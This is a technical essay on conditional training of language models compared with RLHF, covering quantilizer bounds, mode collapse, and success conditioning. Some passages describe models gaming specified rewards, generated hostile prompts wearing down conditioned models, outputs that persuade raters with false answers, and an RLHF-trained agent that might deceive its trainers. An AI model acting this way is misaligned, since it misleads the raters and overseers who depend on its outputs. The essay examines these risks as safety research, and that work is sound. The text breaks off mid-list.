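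The token must also occur in the relevant context, preferably often. The formula weights each divergence by P(c), so an error after a token that marks 1% of the texts adds 1% as much to the loss as the same error would if the token marked all of them. A model with limited capacity can therefore be least accurate at the rare, extreme scores that users are most tempted to request.

### Recovering the prediction and the preference

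A model trained with both tokens retains more than the distribution of good texts. For the question about the capital, an ideal one supplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| P(good) | 0.60 |
| P(Canberra \| good) | 0.75 |
| P(Canberra \| bad) | 0.125 |

As before, weighting the two answers by the frequency of each token gives back the base distribution's 0.50, the prediction of what people write. The same three numbers also contain the raters' preference, which comes out through Bayes' rule in its odds form:

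P(good | x) / P(bad | x) = [ P(x | good) / P(x | bad) ] · [ P(good) / P(bad) ]

For "Canberra", the first ratio is 0.75 / 0.125 = 6 and the second is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Their product is 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.90. For "Sydney", the ratios are 0.25 / 0.875 and 1.5, which give a probability of 0.30. These are the approval rates from the start of the example. So the model contains an implied classifier, a rule for predicting how raters will judge a given text, even though nobody trained a separate one.

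A user who has both parts can combine them in other ways. For example, RLHF with β = 0.25 and a reward of 1 for a good rating would multiply the base odds of "Canberra" by e^((0.9 − 0.3)/0.25), or about 11, giving a probability of 0.92. The user can calculate this from the three numbers without further training, but can't recover those numbers from the 0.92 alone.

Recovery has two requirements in practice. The model must predict the score, because without P(good) nobody knows how to weight the two distributions. The weights must also change as the text proceeds, because each word is evidence about the rating. Suppose that 5% of the good "Canberra" texts go on to mock the person who asked, and 80% of the bad ones do. Once the text says "Canberra", the weights are no longer 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.9 and 0.1. The right forecast that mockery follows is

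0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125

The old weights would give 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.35, nearly three times too much.

A program can do the updating by running the model on the same text twice, once after the "good" token and once after the "bad" token. The model needs to forecast the score only once, at the start, to give the program its initial weights, P(good) and P(bad). The program then multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding run gave to the next word, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

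Small errors can build up in this calculation. If the ratio of the two probabilities is 1% too high at every token, the ratio for the whole text is about 7 times too high after 200 tokens, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 66 to 1. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but the implied classifier is probably less reliable for a long text than for a single sentence.

### Which methods allow it

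Conditional pretraining meets the conditions best. Korbak and colleagues use fixed data and a plain log loss, and the control tokens are part of the predicted text. Because they label each sentence separately, calculating the exact base probability of a whole document would mean summing over every possible sequence of labels, which is 1,024 sequences for ten sentences. A user can avoid this sum by sampling. If the model writes its own control tokens, with neither blocked, and the user then deletes them, the remaining text is a sample from the model's estimate of the base distribution. The 1% of sentences without a token allow a rougher check of that estimate.

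Human raters disagree, so a 0.90 approval rate for "Canberra" is a real frequency. Korbak and colleagues instead used automatic scorers, which always give the same sentence the same label, so the implied classifier has a slightly different meaning in their experiments. For a complete sentence, a perfect model's implied probability of "good" would be 0 or 1, and any value in between reflects the model's error in imitating the scorer.

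The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also keeps prediction and preference separate. It gives a probability for each possible return and for each action given that return. Users can therefore recover the players' ordinary action frequencies by averaging the action probabilities over the 121 returns, weighted by how likely each return is. The model predicts the return probabilities again at every step from what is on the screen, so nobody has to update them by hand. The user has to read these probabilities before the program shifts them toward higher returns and excludes unlikely returns.

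The standard decision transformer meets only some of the conditions. For games with a fixed set of buttons, its data are fixed and its loss is a plain log loss, so its action probabilities have the intended meaning for returns that occur in the data. But it does not forecast the return, so recovering the base distribution requires a second model. Some information about preference is still available without one. In the Australian example, dividing the ratio for "Canberra" (6) by the ratio for "Sydney" (2/7) shows that the odds of a good rating are 21 times as high for "Canberra". This comparison doesn't require P(good), but it doesn't show whether raters like nearly everything or nearly nothing. For robots, the standard version outputs a single action, so there are no probabilities to interpret.

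Upside-down reinforcement learning uses log loss on actions, but it does not predict the return, and its memory holds only the best episodes. Counting how often each return occurs in that memory could supply the missing return probabilities, but the result would be the base distribution of the memory, which excludes behaviour from earlier, discarded episodes.

Quark departs furthest from the proof because it adds a penalty, trains on its own output and never predicts the reward token. The penalty requires developers to keep the original model, so the original predictions remain available. For a single round, developers could also remove the effect of the penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, the trained model gave "Canberra" 0.70, and 1.25 × 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.50 gives the 0.75 found in the best group. This calculation works only if training has reached its optimum, and it does not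 show how likely a text was to enter the best group.

### How far conditioning can move the output

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which gives a precise form to the hope that conditioning will exploit raters less than maximisation does. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer sorts the actions of a base distribution by expected utility, then chooses at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. With q = 1 the agent imitates the person, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions a person might take.

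Conditioning on the top fraction cannot raise the probability of anything by more than a factor of 1/q. For an output x,

P(x | top q) = P(x and in the top q) / q ≤ P(x) / q

since x cannot be in the top group more often than it occurs at all. With q = 0.2, an output that the base distribution produces once in 10,000 times can rise to at most once in 2,000. If that output had the highest score of all, a pure maximiser would produce it every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the same bound for the case where several actions tie at the edge of the group.

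The bound extends to harm that the score doesn't measure. If each action's unmeasured harm is zero or more, the average harm under a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. MIRI puts this limit at 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth, and reports that no other strategy does better under such a limit on harm. For example, if a score never underrates a text and overrates ordinary texts by 0.02 on average, it overrates texts in the top-scoring fifth by at most 0.10 on average.

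The condition that the score never underrates a text matters. Carey shows that quantilizers give the best guarantee when the score can underrate an action by only a limited amount. When overrating is limited but underrating is not, plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

The same inequality holds for any control token, with P(c) in place of q. In the Australian example, "good" marks 60% of the texts, so conditioning on it can multiply a probability by at most 1.67, and it multiplies the probability of "Canberra" by 1.5. For a numerical target, the bound depends on how common the return is. The factor can reach 10 for a return that occurs in 10% of episodes, and a million for one that occurs once in a million episodes. In some Atari games, the decision transformer was given targets higher than the return of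 the best recorded episode, and no bound exists for those.

Applying the token repeatedly weakens the limit. If the model assigns "good" a probability of 0.6 before each of ten sentences and the program forces it every time, the factor can reach (1/0.6)^10, or about 165. With a probability of 0.99, it can reach only about 1.1. Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

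In Quark, Lu and colleagues sort the continuations of all their prompts together into five groups and request the best. This resembles a quantilizer with q = 0.2, but the limit of a fivefold increase in probability applies to the whole pool, whereas a user supplies one prompt. The limit for a single prompt depends on what share of its continuations reaches the pool's best fifth, so it is loosest for provocative prompts, where protection matters most. If only 1 in 50 of a prompt's continuations reaches the best fifth, conditioning can multiply an output's probability by up to 50, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. For a harmless prompt with 80% of its continuations in the best fifth, the factor is at most 1.25.

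*Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which concerns a different reinforcement learning method from Quark, explains that a reward of 5 may be a great success on a hard input and a poor result on an easy one. An output's rank among outputs for many inputs is therefore not a valid quantile for any one input. The method instead ranks 25 outputs for the same input against one another. Quark could do the same, but it would have to generate several continuations for each prompt in every round.

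A trained network also only approximates the distribution that the bound describes. Carey attributes the error to learning from samples of the base distribution and imitating the selected group imperfectly. To see how much this matters, he built three tasks in which the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. In one, the designer wants a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the reward is for leaning forward. The reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring episodes that people had recorded.

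The quantilizers did better than the reward maximisers on the designer's true measure in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, choosing the top 1% helped substantially with the robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The pinball result is the most awkward, because pinball is the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee. With 380 recorded games and simple imitation learning, approximation error may well have outweighed the benefit of selection.

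### Whether variety survives

On this view, a correct conditioned model should be as varied as the texts that earned the score, which can be less varied than the base distribution. In the Australian example, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.562 after "good" because the approved answers are less varied. Published measurements test only indirectly whether a model is as varied as the texts that earned the score.

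Korbak and colleagues measured the variety of words across 2,048 samples from each model. Conditional training reduced it somewhat compared with standard pretraining, but it did not collapse. Lu and colleagues measured the number of distinct word pairs in a text relative to its length. On prompts meant to draw offensive text, Quark and PPO both scored 0.80, against 0.85 for the original GPT-2. On story prompts, Quark scored 0.82 and PPO 0.81. These figures give little support to the idea that conditioning keeps more variety than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, although Quark has a penalty too. The measure is also crude, because ten continuations that tell the same story in different words can score well.

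Critics have argued this point using text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered in 2022. Users noticed that it was strangely certain about particular outcomes when many answers would have been reasonable. This loss of variety is known as mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* at first attributed it to RLHF, on the grounds that next-token training favours calibration, so a model should keep as much entropy as the data allow, whereas reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy.

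The attribution was wrong. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, its name for supervised tuning on texts by people and on model samples that raters had given 7 out of 7. The RLHF model was its successor, text-davinci-003. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the training-data supplier Scale AI, describes the two models in the same way.

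This seems to count against the claim that conditioning protects variety, because imitating highly rated samples is close to predicting text given a high rating, and the resulting model still lost variety. If the claim were true, text-davinci-002 should also have been more varied than text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found the opposite on two prompts, where text-davinci-002 collapsed and text-davinci-003 did not. It suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to the original distribution, while ordinary tuning usually has no such constraint. The critics themselves suspect that the collapse comes from too much tuning of any sort, or from some technical detail.

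Supporters answer that tuning a model on ratings of its own outputs can amount to a step of reinforcement learning, and that this possibility is relevant to repeated conditioning in general. They think models trained on narrow tasks, such as chess models conditioned on the game's result, are closer to their proposal. They admit they know of nobody who has checked whether those models have lost variety.

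The reply is plausible given what is known about the training data. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If the previously trained models had already lost variety, a perfect predictor of their best samples would have lost it too. For example, if they answered "Canberra" 95% of the time and raters approved at the usual rates, 98% of the approved samples would be "Canberra". A perfect predictor of those samples would give "Canberra" a probability of 0.98, although people write it only half the time.

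The explanation is not proven. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained the earlier models, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* treats the variety in text-davinci-003's outputs as evidence against blaming mode collapse on samples from RLHF models. The two models may also have had different training data, and the test used only two prompts.

FeedME also lacks most of what the argument for conditioning relies on. It drops the lower-rated samples and uses no control token, so it resembles filtering more than conditional training. The resulting model has no "bad" distribution to compare with the good one, and it doesn't forecast the rating. Nobody can recover the base distribution from it either. The case therefore counts against the loose claim that supervised learning on good texts preserves variety, but it leaves open what happens when a model learns all the ratings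 from a fixed and varied collection. A fair test would train models by both methods on the same known data and compare the variety of their outputs with the variety of that data.

### Bad text on request

A model that can reproduce the base distribution must also model bad text. After the "bad" token, the ideal model in the Australian example names Sydney 87.5% of the time, and a model with toxicity labels writes offensive sentences. A company can block the token in its own product, but anyone who has the model's weights can put it in front of a text.

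Blocking the token does not stop a determined user either. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write 20 new hostile prompts per round, modelled on earlier ones that had worked well. They put "good" before each prompt and blocked "bad" in the response. For toxicity and personal data, the conditioned models resisted better than ordinary ones, by up to a factor of ten. Even so, their responses kept getting worse on average through all ten rounds, without clearly levelling off.

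The weakness may be partly due to the token's position. In this test, "good" comes before the hostile prompt, so the model has to continue an offensive opening that is labeled good. Such openings rarely follow "good" in the training data, and when they do, the text after them may also be unpleasant.

The objection is consistent with the model being a predictor, since a good predictor of text that includes abuse will sometimes predict abuse. But it does limit the safety argument. The quantilizer bound restricts how much harm conditioning can add to that in the base distribution, and MIRI stresses that the result depends strongly on the designer's choice of base distribution. After a hostile prompt, the relevant base distribution is the text that usually follows such prompts. That text is often abusive, so even a small multiple of its rate of abuse is high.

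## The case that conditioning is reinforcement learning by another route

Conditional training and reinforcement learning use different objectives, but the same distribution can be optimal for both. Critics of the predictor view take this as a sign that conditioning is a kind of reinforcement learning. An exact result about RLHF and a more recent theorem about imitating success support their view.

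### The same target

For an original model p₀ and a tuned model q, RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · D( q ‖ p₀ )

To find the best q, define a target distribution

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · [ log p*(x) − log p₀(x) + log Z ]. If we put this into J(q), the terms with log p₀ cancel and leave

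J(q) = β · log Z − β · D( q ‖ p* )

Only the last term, a penalty, depends on q, and it is zero when q = p*. So p* is the optimum, as Korbak and colleagues show in their 2022 paper on KL penalties. Tuning moves the model towards a fixed target distribution, and the reward and β matter only because they define that target.

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that raters approve, r(x) = log P(good | x), and β = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the target is p₀(x) · P(good | x) / Z. Z is the sum of p₀(x) · P(good | x) over all texts, which is P(good), so the target is exactly P(x | good), the distribution that conditional training fits.

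In the Australian example, the reward is log 0.9 for "Canberra" and log 0.3 for "Sydney". Three policies compare as follows:

| Probability of "Canberra" | Average reward | KL divergence from the base | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 0.75 | −0.38 | 0.13 | −0.51 |
| 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 |

The conditioned distribution does best. Always answering "Canberra" does worse than leaving the model alone, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward.

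RLHF matches conditioning only if the reward is based on the logarithm of the approval rate. Suppose three answers have approval rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Conditioning on approval multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 1.5, and the odds of the second over the third by 2. If the reward is the approval rate itself, RLHF multiplies both odds by the same factor, e^(0.3/β), so no value of β reproduces conditioning.

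A reward model's scores are usually not log-probabilities of approval, but the result can be extended to them. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimum, so any reward with an upper limit can be divided by β and shifted until it is never above zero. Its exponential then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of some event. Korbak and colleagues use an event of this kind, which they call optimality. In this sense, every such RLHF optimum is a conditional distribution. The general claim is weaker than the special case because nobody has labelled texts for "optimality", and the event is defined only by the chosen reward and β.

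### Repeating the procedure

Conditioning once moves "Canberra" from 0.50 to 0.75. Suppose developers then sample new texts from the conditioned model, have the same raters label them, and train again on the result:

| Round | "Canberra" in the training texts | Share rated good | "Canberra" after "good" | β with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1/2 |
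| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.964 | 1/3 |

Each round multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by 3, the ratio of the two approval rates. After n rounds, the distribution is proportional to

p₀(x) · P(good | x)ⁿ = p₀(x) · exp( n · log P(good | x) )

which is the RLHF optimum for the same reward with β = 1/n. More rounds correspond to a weaker penalty, and in the limit the model always answers "Canberra", like a pure reward maximiser. Every round is ordinary log-loss training on labelled text, yet the sequence as a whole maximises reward.

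Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for models trained on the outputs people pick. Their motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. Users pick one, and their picks end up in datasets that may be used to train later models. The paper assumes that a user picks each of K candidates with a probability proportional to e^r. In the limit of large K, each round of training on the picks multiplies every output's probability by e^r before rescaling, so t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t. With only four candidates, no output's probability can rise more than fourfold in a round.

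If the model trains only on selected outputs, its distribution converges to the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could produce, and the variation in reward shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution perfectly each time it is retrained.

Mixing original data into every round prevents the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded KL divergence of the reference distribution, while its average e^r still rises above the starting level. In the Australian example, suppose half of each round's training texts come from the original data and half are newly generated texts that raters approved. The model, trained on this mixture without tokens, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.625 after one round, 0.667 after two and 0.679 after three, and the probability settles at 0.683. The resulting distribution is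 neither the base distribution nor a conditional distribution of it.

Quark repeats conditioning too, since it gathers new texts by asking the current model for its top group. But several details separate it from the formula:

- Old samples stay in the pool. With "good" and "bad" in place of Quark's ranked groups, and equally many new texts per round, this alone would give "Canberra" 0.75, 0.83 and 0.87 after "good", compared with 0.75, 0.90 and 0.964 in the table.
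- The formula assumes a fixed standard for "good", but Quark's standard rises as the pool improves.
- The KL penalty at each token mixes the original model's predictions back in, whereas the penalty in RLHF leads to a multiplication by e^(r/β). With the default β of 0.05, the original model gets a weight of about 5% in the mixture.

A given number of Quark rounds therefore does not correspond to an exact value of β. Experiments by Lu and colleagues still show the effect of repetition clearly. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The figure was 18.3% when Quark collected all its samples from the original GPT-2, and 3.5% when it sampled from the current model with the top token. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 52% on a separate set of test prompts. Conditioning on the original model's own samples thus removed much of the toxicity, and training on samples from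 the improved model removed most of the rest.

### Imitating success as a cautious improvement

The match with RLHF concerns a reward on a logarithmic scale. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), Daniel Russo of Columbia Business School instead connects conditioning with plain success rates. Russo studies success conditioning, which means imitating the actions taken in episodes that ended in success. For a text, success might be a correct answer or a good rating.

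Let π₀ be the policy that produced the data. Write Q(s, a) for the probability of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) for the average of Q over the actions π₀ takes there. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action with twice the average chance of success becomes twice as likely. Russo proves that π₊ is also the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, look for the largest improvement that doesn't move too far from the current policy. They estimate the improvement to first order, scoring each changed decision as if the agent still reached the same states and followed the old policy afterwards.

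In Russo's problem, the distance from the old policy is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ π₀(a) · ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²

The limit applies to this divergence summed over the states that successful episodes visit. Its size comes from the data. At each state, the relevant quantity is what Russo calls action-influence, the squared ratio of the spread of success rates across actions to their average:

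I(s) = ( standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s) )²

It is large when the choice of action strongly affects success, and zero when all actions are equally good or the old policy always takes the same action.

At every state, the improvement from changing that one decision, relative to V(s), equals both the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies and the action-influence. In the Australian example, all three are 0.25. Approval rises from 0.60 to 0.75, a relative improvement of 0.25. The probabilities of the two answers change by factors of 1.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. The approval rates of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the action-influence is (0.3/0.6)² = 0.25. Giving "Canberra" a probability above 0.75 would exceed the trust region's limit, so this policy is the best it allows.

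Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the chance of success. From any state, the new policy's chance of success is at least (1 + I(s)) times the old policy's. This guarantee applies to the event that defines success and may not hold for a proxy, such as a return above some threshold.

Russo's theorem also explains how the method fails. In his example, an agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy picks each half the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After conditioning on success, the agent picks them with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so its success rate becomes

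0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always picking the better arm would give a success rate of 0.505. Conditioning closes only 1% of the gap to that rate, because success is only weak evidence of which arm the agent used. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement. Repeating the conditioning works here too, but each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by only about 1.02, so it takes 230 rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

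The chi-squared limit is especially strict about rare actions. If the old policy chooses an action once in a million times, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets a new policy choose it up to about 0.1% of the time. A limit of 1 on the KL divergence used in RLHF would allow up to about 9.5%. The chi-squared limit is less strict about dropping actions, and it lets a policy concentrate on one action if the old policy already took it often.

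Because the three quantities are equal, developers can estimate the first-order improvement without collecting new ratings. They compare the two models' action probabilities at states from held-out successful episodes and add up the chi-squared divergences. This works for exact conditioning, but a badly trained network could also move away from the old policy through error. Russo leaves open how reliable the measure is in large-scale training.

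### The first step and the later ones

Conditioning has a closer link with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that runs the current policy and makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, failed episodes contribute nothing to the update, so it points in the same direction as log-loss training on the successful episodes alone. Russo shows that the log-loss slope is larger by a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the current success rate, and that adjusting the step size can compensate for this.

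Suppose a single number θ, the log-odds of "Canberra", controls the model in the Australian example. At the start, when the probability of "Canberra" is 0.50, approval rises by 0.15 per unit of θ. The log loss on approved texts falls by 0.25 per unit, which equals 0.15 divided by the starting approval rate of 0.60.

After this step, the procedures diverge if the training texts stay the same. When the probability of "Canberra" reaches 0.75, the log-loss slope on the original approved texts is zero, so log-loss training stops. The slope for REINFORCE is still 0.11, because raising the probability further would earn more approval. If developers drew fresh texts after every small step, log-loss training on the approved ones would also continue, and it would be identical to REINFORCE. Russo treats REINFORCE as a special case of success conditioning in which the data are always new.

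The result applies when training starts from the policy that produced the data, as when developers tune a model on its own best answers. Conditional pretraining starts from random weights and learns from texts that people wrote, so its first gradient step is not a REINFORCE step for its own policy.

### Whether RLHF produces a conditioned predictor

The equivalence can also support the predictor view. If RLHF and conditioning aim at the same distribution, a model tuned with RLHF may still be a predictor, with the condition built into its weights. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that RLHF produces an agent that chooses its outputs to obtain reward, possibly while deceiving the people who train it. If the model is a predictor, developers can look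 for a safe condition and select a reward that produces it, but they have no reason to expect a different condition to stop an agent from pursuing its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues describe how the hypothesis could fail. A good predictor of human text needs some machinery for modelling people who plan and pursue goals. RLHF requires much less than general prediction, so training might remove the rest of the predictor and leave a model that uses the planning machinery to choose outputs directly. They think developers could counter this by mixing pretraining into RLHF or using a KL penalty, since either would force the model to keep its general predictive ability.

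RLHF may also produce an agent rather than a conditioned predictor because the agent is simpler. A prompt supplies the condition from outside the model, but RLHF has to store it in the weights. If "the kind of text these raters like" takes a long description, an agent with a simple goal that works out what the raters want may be a simpler solution, and training may favour simple solutions. A control token only partly helps, because it selects the condition but the network must still store what "good" means.

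If the result of Korbak and colleagues held exactly in practice, RL with a KL penalty would be equivalent to conditioning. In *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of their work that covers fine-tuning, Hubinger and colleagues note signs that it does not hold exactly. One is mode collapse in models tuned with RL, which the exact optimum would not show. The direction of the KL divergence may explain this. Log-loss training minimises D(p* ‖ q), where p* is the target distribution and q is the model's, while RLHF minimises D(q ‖ p*). Suppose a model omits an answer that has a probability of 1% in the target, and spreads that 1% proportionally over the other answers. At β = 1 this lowers the RLHF objective by only 0.01, but it makes the log loss infinite. If the model instead gives 1% of its probability to text that never occurs in the target, the log loss rises by only 0.01, but the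 RLHF objective falls to minus infinity. Both divergences are zero at the same optimum, but a model that falls short of it will tend to be too narrow after RLHF and too broad after log-loss training.

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know what they have conditioned the model on. A reward for helpfulness might lead the model to predict a very helpful AI or one that only pretends to be helpful, since both fit the training results. A reward for beautiful pictures might condition the model on a more beautiful world, on one rater's taste, or on a person who wants that rater's approval. To reduce the ambiguity, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property, then using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They also suggest capping the size of rewards to limit how far the update can go.

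Conditional training makes the condition explicit, since "good" means that the scorer approved the text. But this does not show who or what would have written such a text. By Bayes' rule, if the scorer approves texts by sincere and pretending authors equally often, conditioning on approval leaves the ratio between them the same as in the data.

### Extreme scores

Some supporters of conditioning concede that it also exploits the raters, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. They think the problem comes from the highest-scoring outputs themselves, whichever method a developer uses to find them.

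The formula for repetition shows why. P(good | x)ⁿ is also the probability that n raters, judging independently, all approve a text. So conditioning once on the approval of a whole panel, running n rounds with a single rater, and using RLHF with a log-probability reward and β = 1/n all lead to the same distribution. Suppose one text in 1,000 gives a false answer so persuasive that every rater approves it, while "Canberra" and "Sydney" split the rest equally:

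| Number of raters who must all approve, or rounds | β | "Canberra" | Persuasive false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.749 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.987 |

Selection at first makes the model more accurate, because raters usually recognise the right answer. With further selection the model becomes less accurate, because the only answer that always persuades raters is false. One reader of *Interactions with other approaches* asked whether the weak penalties common in practice amount to counting each example about 50 times. If so, models trained in practice would be close to the third row of this invented case.

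Hubinger and colleagues consider it an advantage of decision transformers that users can set a moderate target score. But they think the method is more dangerous than ordinary RL tuning when used carelessly, because users can also set extreme targets.

### Why an equal target does not settle the matter

Supporters of the predictor view can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the trained models are alike. After RLHF with the log-probability reward and β = 1, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75 and supplies only that distribution. A conditionally pretrained model gives the same 0.75 after "good", but it also keeps what a user needs to recover the base distribution, which the equivalence does not cover.

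Developers can even reach the target without training anything, by sampling from the original model, having raters judge each text, and discarding the texts that fail. The accepted texts follow P(x | good) exactly, and each one takes 1.67 attempts on average in the example. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the fact that a method shares RLHF's target doesn't show what the method has done to the network. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it, and treat KL-penalised RL and discarding bad samples as two methods for the same inference problem.

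They also draw the opposite conclusion to the critics. They argue that reward maximisation collapses without a KL term, while methods that fit a target distribution without RL achieve comparable results. In their view, RLHF succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, and calling it reinforcement learning only redescribes it. Russo's theorem supports similar caution about labels, because P(x | good) maximises both a logarithmic reward with a KL penalty and a plain success rate under a chi-squared limit. The fact that a distribution solves an RL problem therefore doesn't show that the model must have one particular objective.

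The reply is strongest when the labelled data are fixed. If the model trains on its own samples, it still learns several distributions, but they describe the output of earlier versions of itself. In the second round of the Australian example, the model gives "Canberra" 0.90 after "good" and 0.30 after "bad", and it forecasts "good" with probability 0.75. Averaging the two answers, weighted by the probability of each label, gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75, which is the first round's output. The model no longer directly gives the original 0.50, which described what people wrote.

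In principle, a user could still work backwards. The second-round model implies approval rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and dividing 0.75 and 0.25 by these rates gives equal numbers, which restores the 50/50 split. But the user would need to know how many rounds there were and have accurate probabilities for answers that have become rare. After ten rounds, "Sydney" would have a probability of about 1 in 59,000. A sample of 85,000 texts, the number of prompts in Quark's toxicity experiment, would contain one or two that name it, too few to estimate how often people originally wrote it.

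Tuning on selected samples without a score token keeps prediction even less separate from preference. Hubinger and colleagues consider training on high-reward samples, as OpenAI did with FeedME, essentially the same as applying the RL update directly. They also warn that a model trained on its own outputs may learn to predict AI systems instead of people, or may make predictions that become true because later versions train on them.

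Quark lies between these cases. It trains on every group, which preserves some variety. When Lu and colleagues trained on the top group alone, toxicity fell further, but the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. The reward tokens also stayed in order, with the worst group's token always producing the most toxic text. But toxicity fell for every token as training went on, so a user who asks the finished model for its worst group gets less toxic text than the same token would have produced earlier in training.

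## The case that a correct prediction can be a bad choice

Some critics accept that a conditioned model predicts well but object to acting on its predictions. When asked for a high score, the model reproduces what people or agents did in the recorded cases that scored highly. Someone who wants a high score needs to know which action tends to lead to one, and that can be a different action when luck or hidden knowledge contributed to the recorded scores. For example, everyone who has won a lottery bought a ticket, but buying tickets loses money on average.

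### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a one-move game with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a bet that gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse bet that never gives exactly 1. The agent whose play was recorded chose among them at random.

Suppose the record holds 600 episodes, 200 for each action. All 200 sure payments returned 1, and so did 100 of the −2.5 bets. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gives the sure payment a probability of 2/3 and the bet a probability of 1/3. An agent that samples from this distribution earns on average

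2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have earned 1 every time. The model's 1/3 is a correct prediction, because a third of the episodes that returned 1 did contain the bet. A larger record would only confirm it. The trouble is that selecting episodes by their return removes every lost bet, so in the selected episodes the bet always wins.

The example is consistent with Russo's proof that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. Conditioning raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from 1/2 to 5/6. But the agent loses 6 points in the remaining sixth of cases, and conditioning on earning 1 doesn't account for that loss.

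Running new trials with the conditioned policy helps, though a larger record doesn't. Each time the agent follows that policy, records the results and conditions on a return of 1 again, the odds that it chooses the sure payment double. Its average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 after one round and 0.61 after two.

A model that forecasts returns as well as actions has the information the agent needs to choose well. It gives a return of 1 a probability of 1/2, and it gives the bet a probability of 1/3, both overall and given a return of 1. By Bayes' rule, the bet returns 1 with probability 1/2 × (1/3) / (1/3) = 1/2. Repeating the calculation for the other returns and actions gives each action's average return, which is highest for the sure payment. In this game, the bad choice therefore comes from the rule "request a return and copy the action", and a different rule could use the same predictions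 to choose better. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer could supply these probabilities because, unlike the standard decision transformer, it forecasts returns.

### Which goals an agent can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for conditioning to work. They call a goal consistently achievable if an agent that requests it reaches it every time. Assume unlimited data, a model that matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and a goal z that occurs in the data. The goal is then consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

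P( sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁ ) = P( sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal = z )

In words, knowing that an episode reached the goal must tell us nothing about how its chance events turned out. The bet violates this because it wins with probability 1/2 overall but with probability 1 in episodes that returned 1. A goal such as "take the sure payment" satisfies it. An earlier draft of the paper required the equality to hold given only the latest state and action, but other researchers found a counterexample. The corrected version uses the whole history, which the agent must also remember.

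Their repair, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that does not depend on luck. It has three phases:

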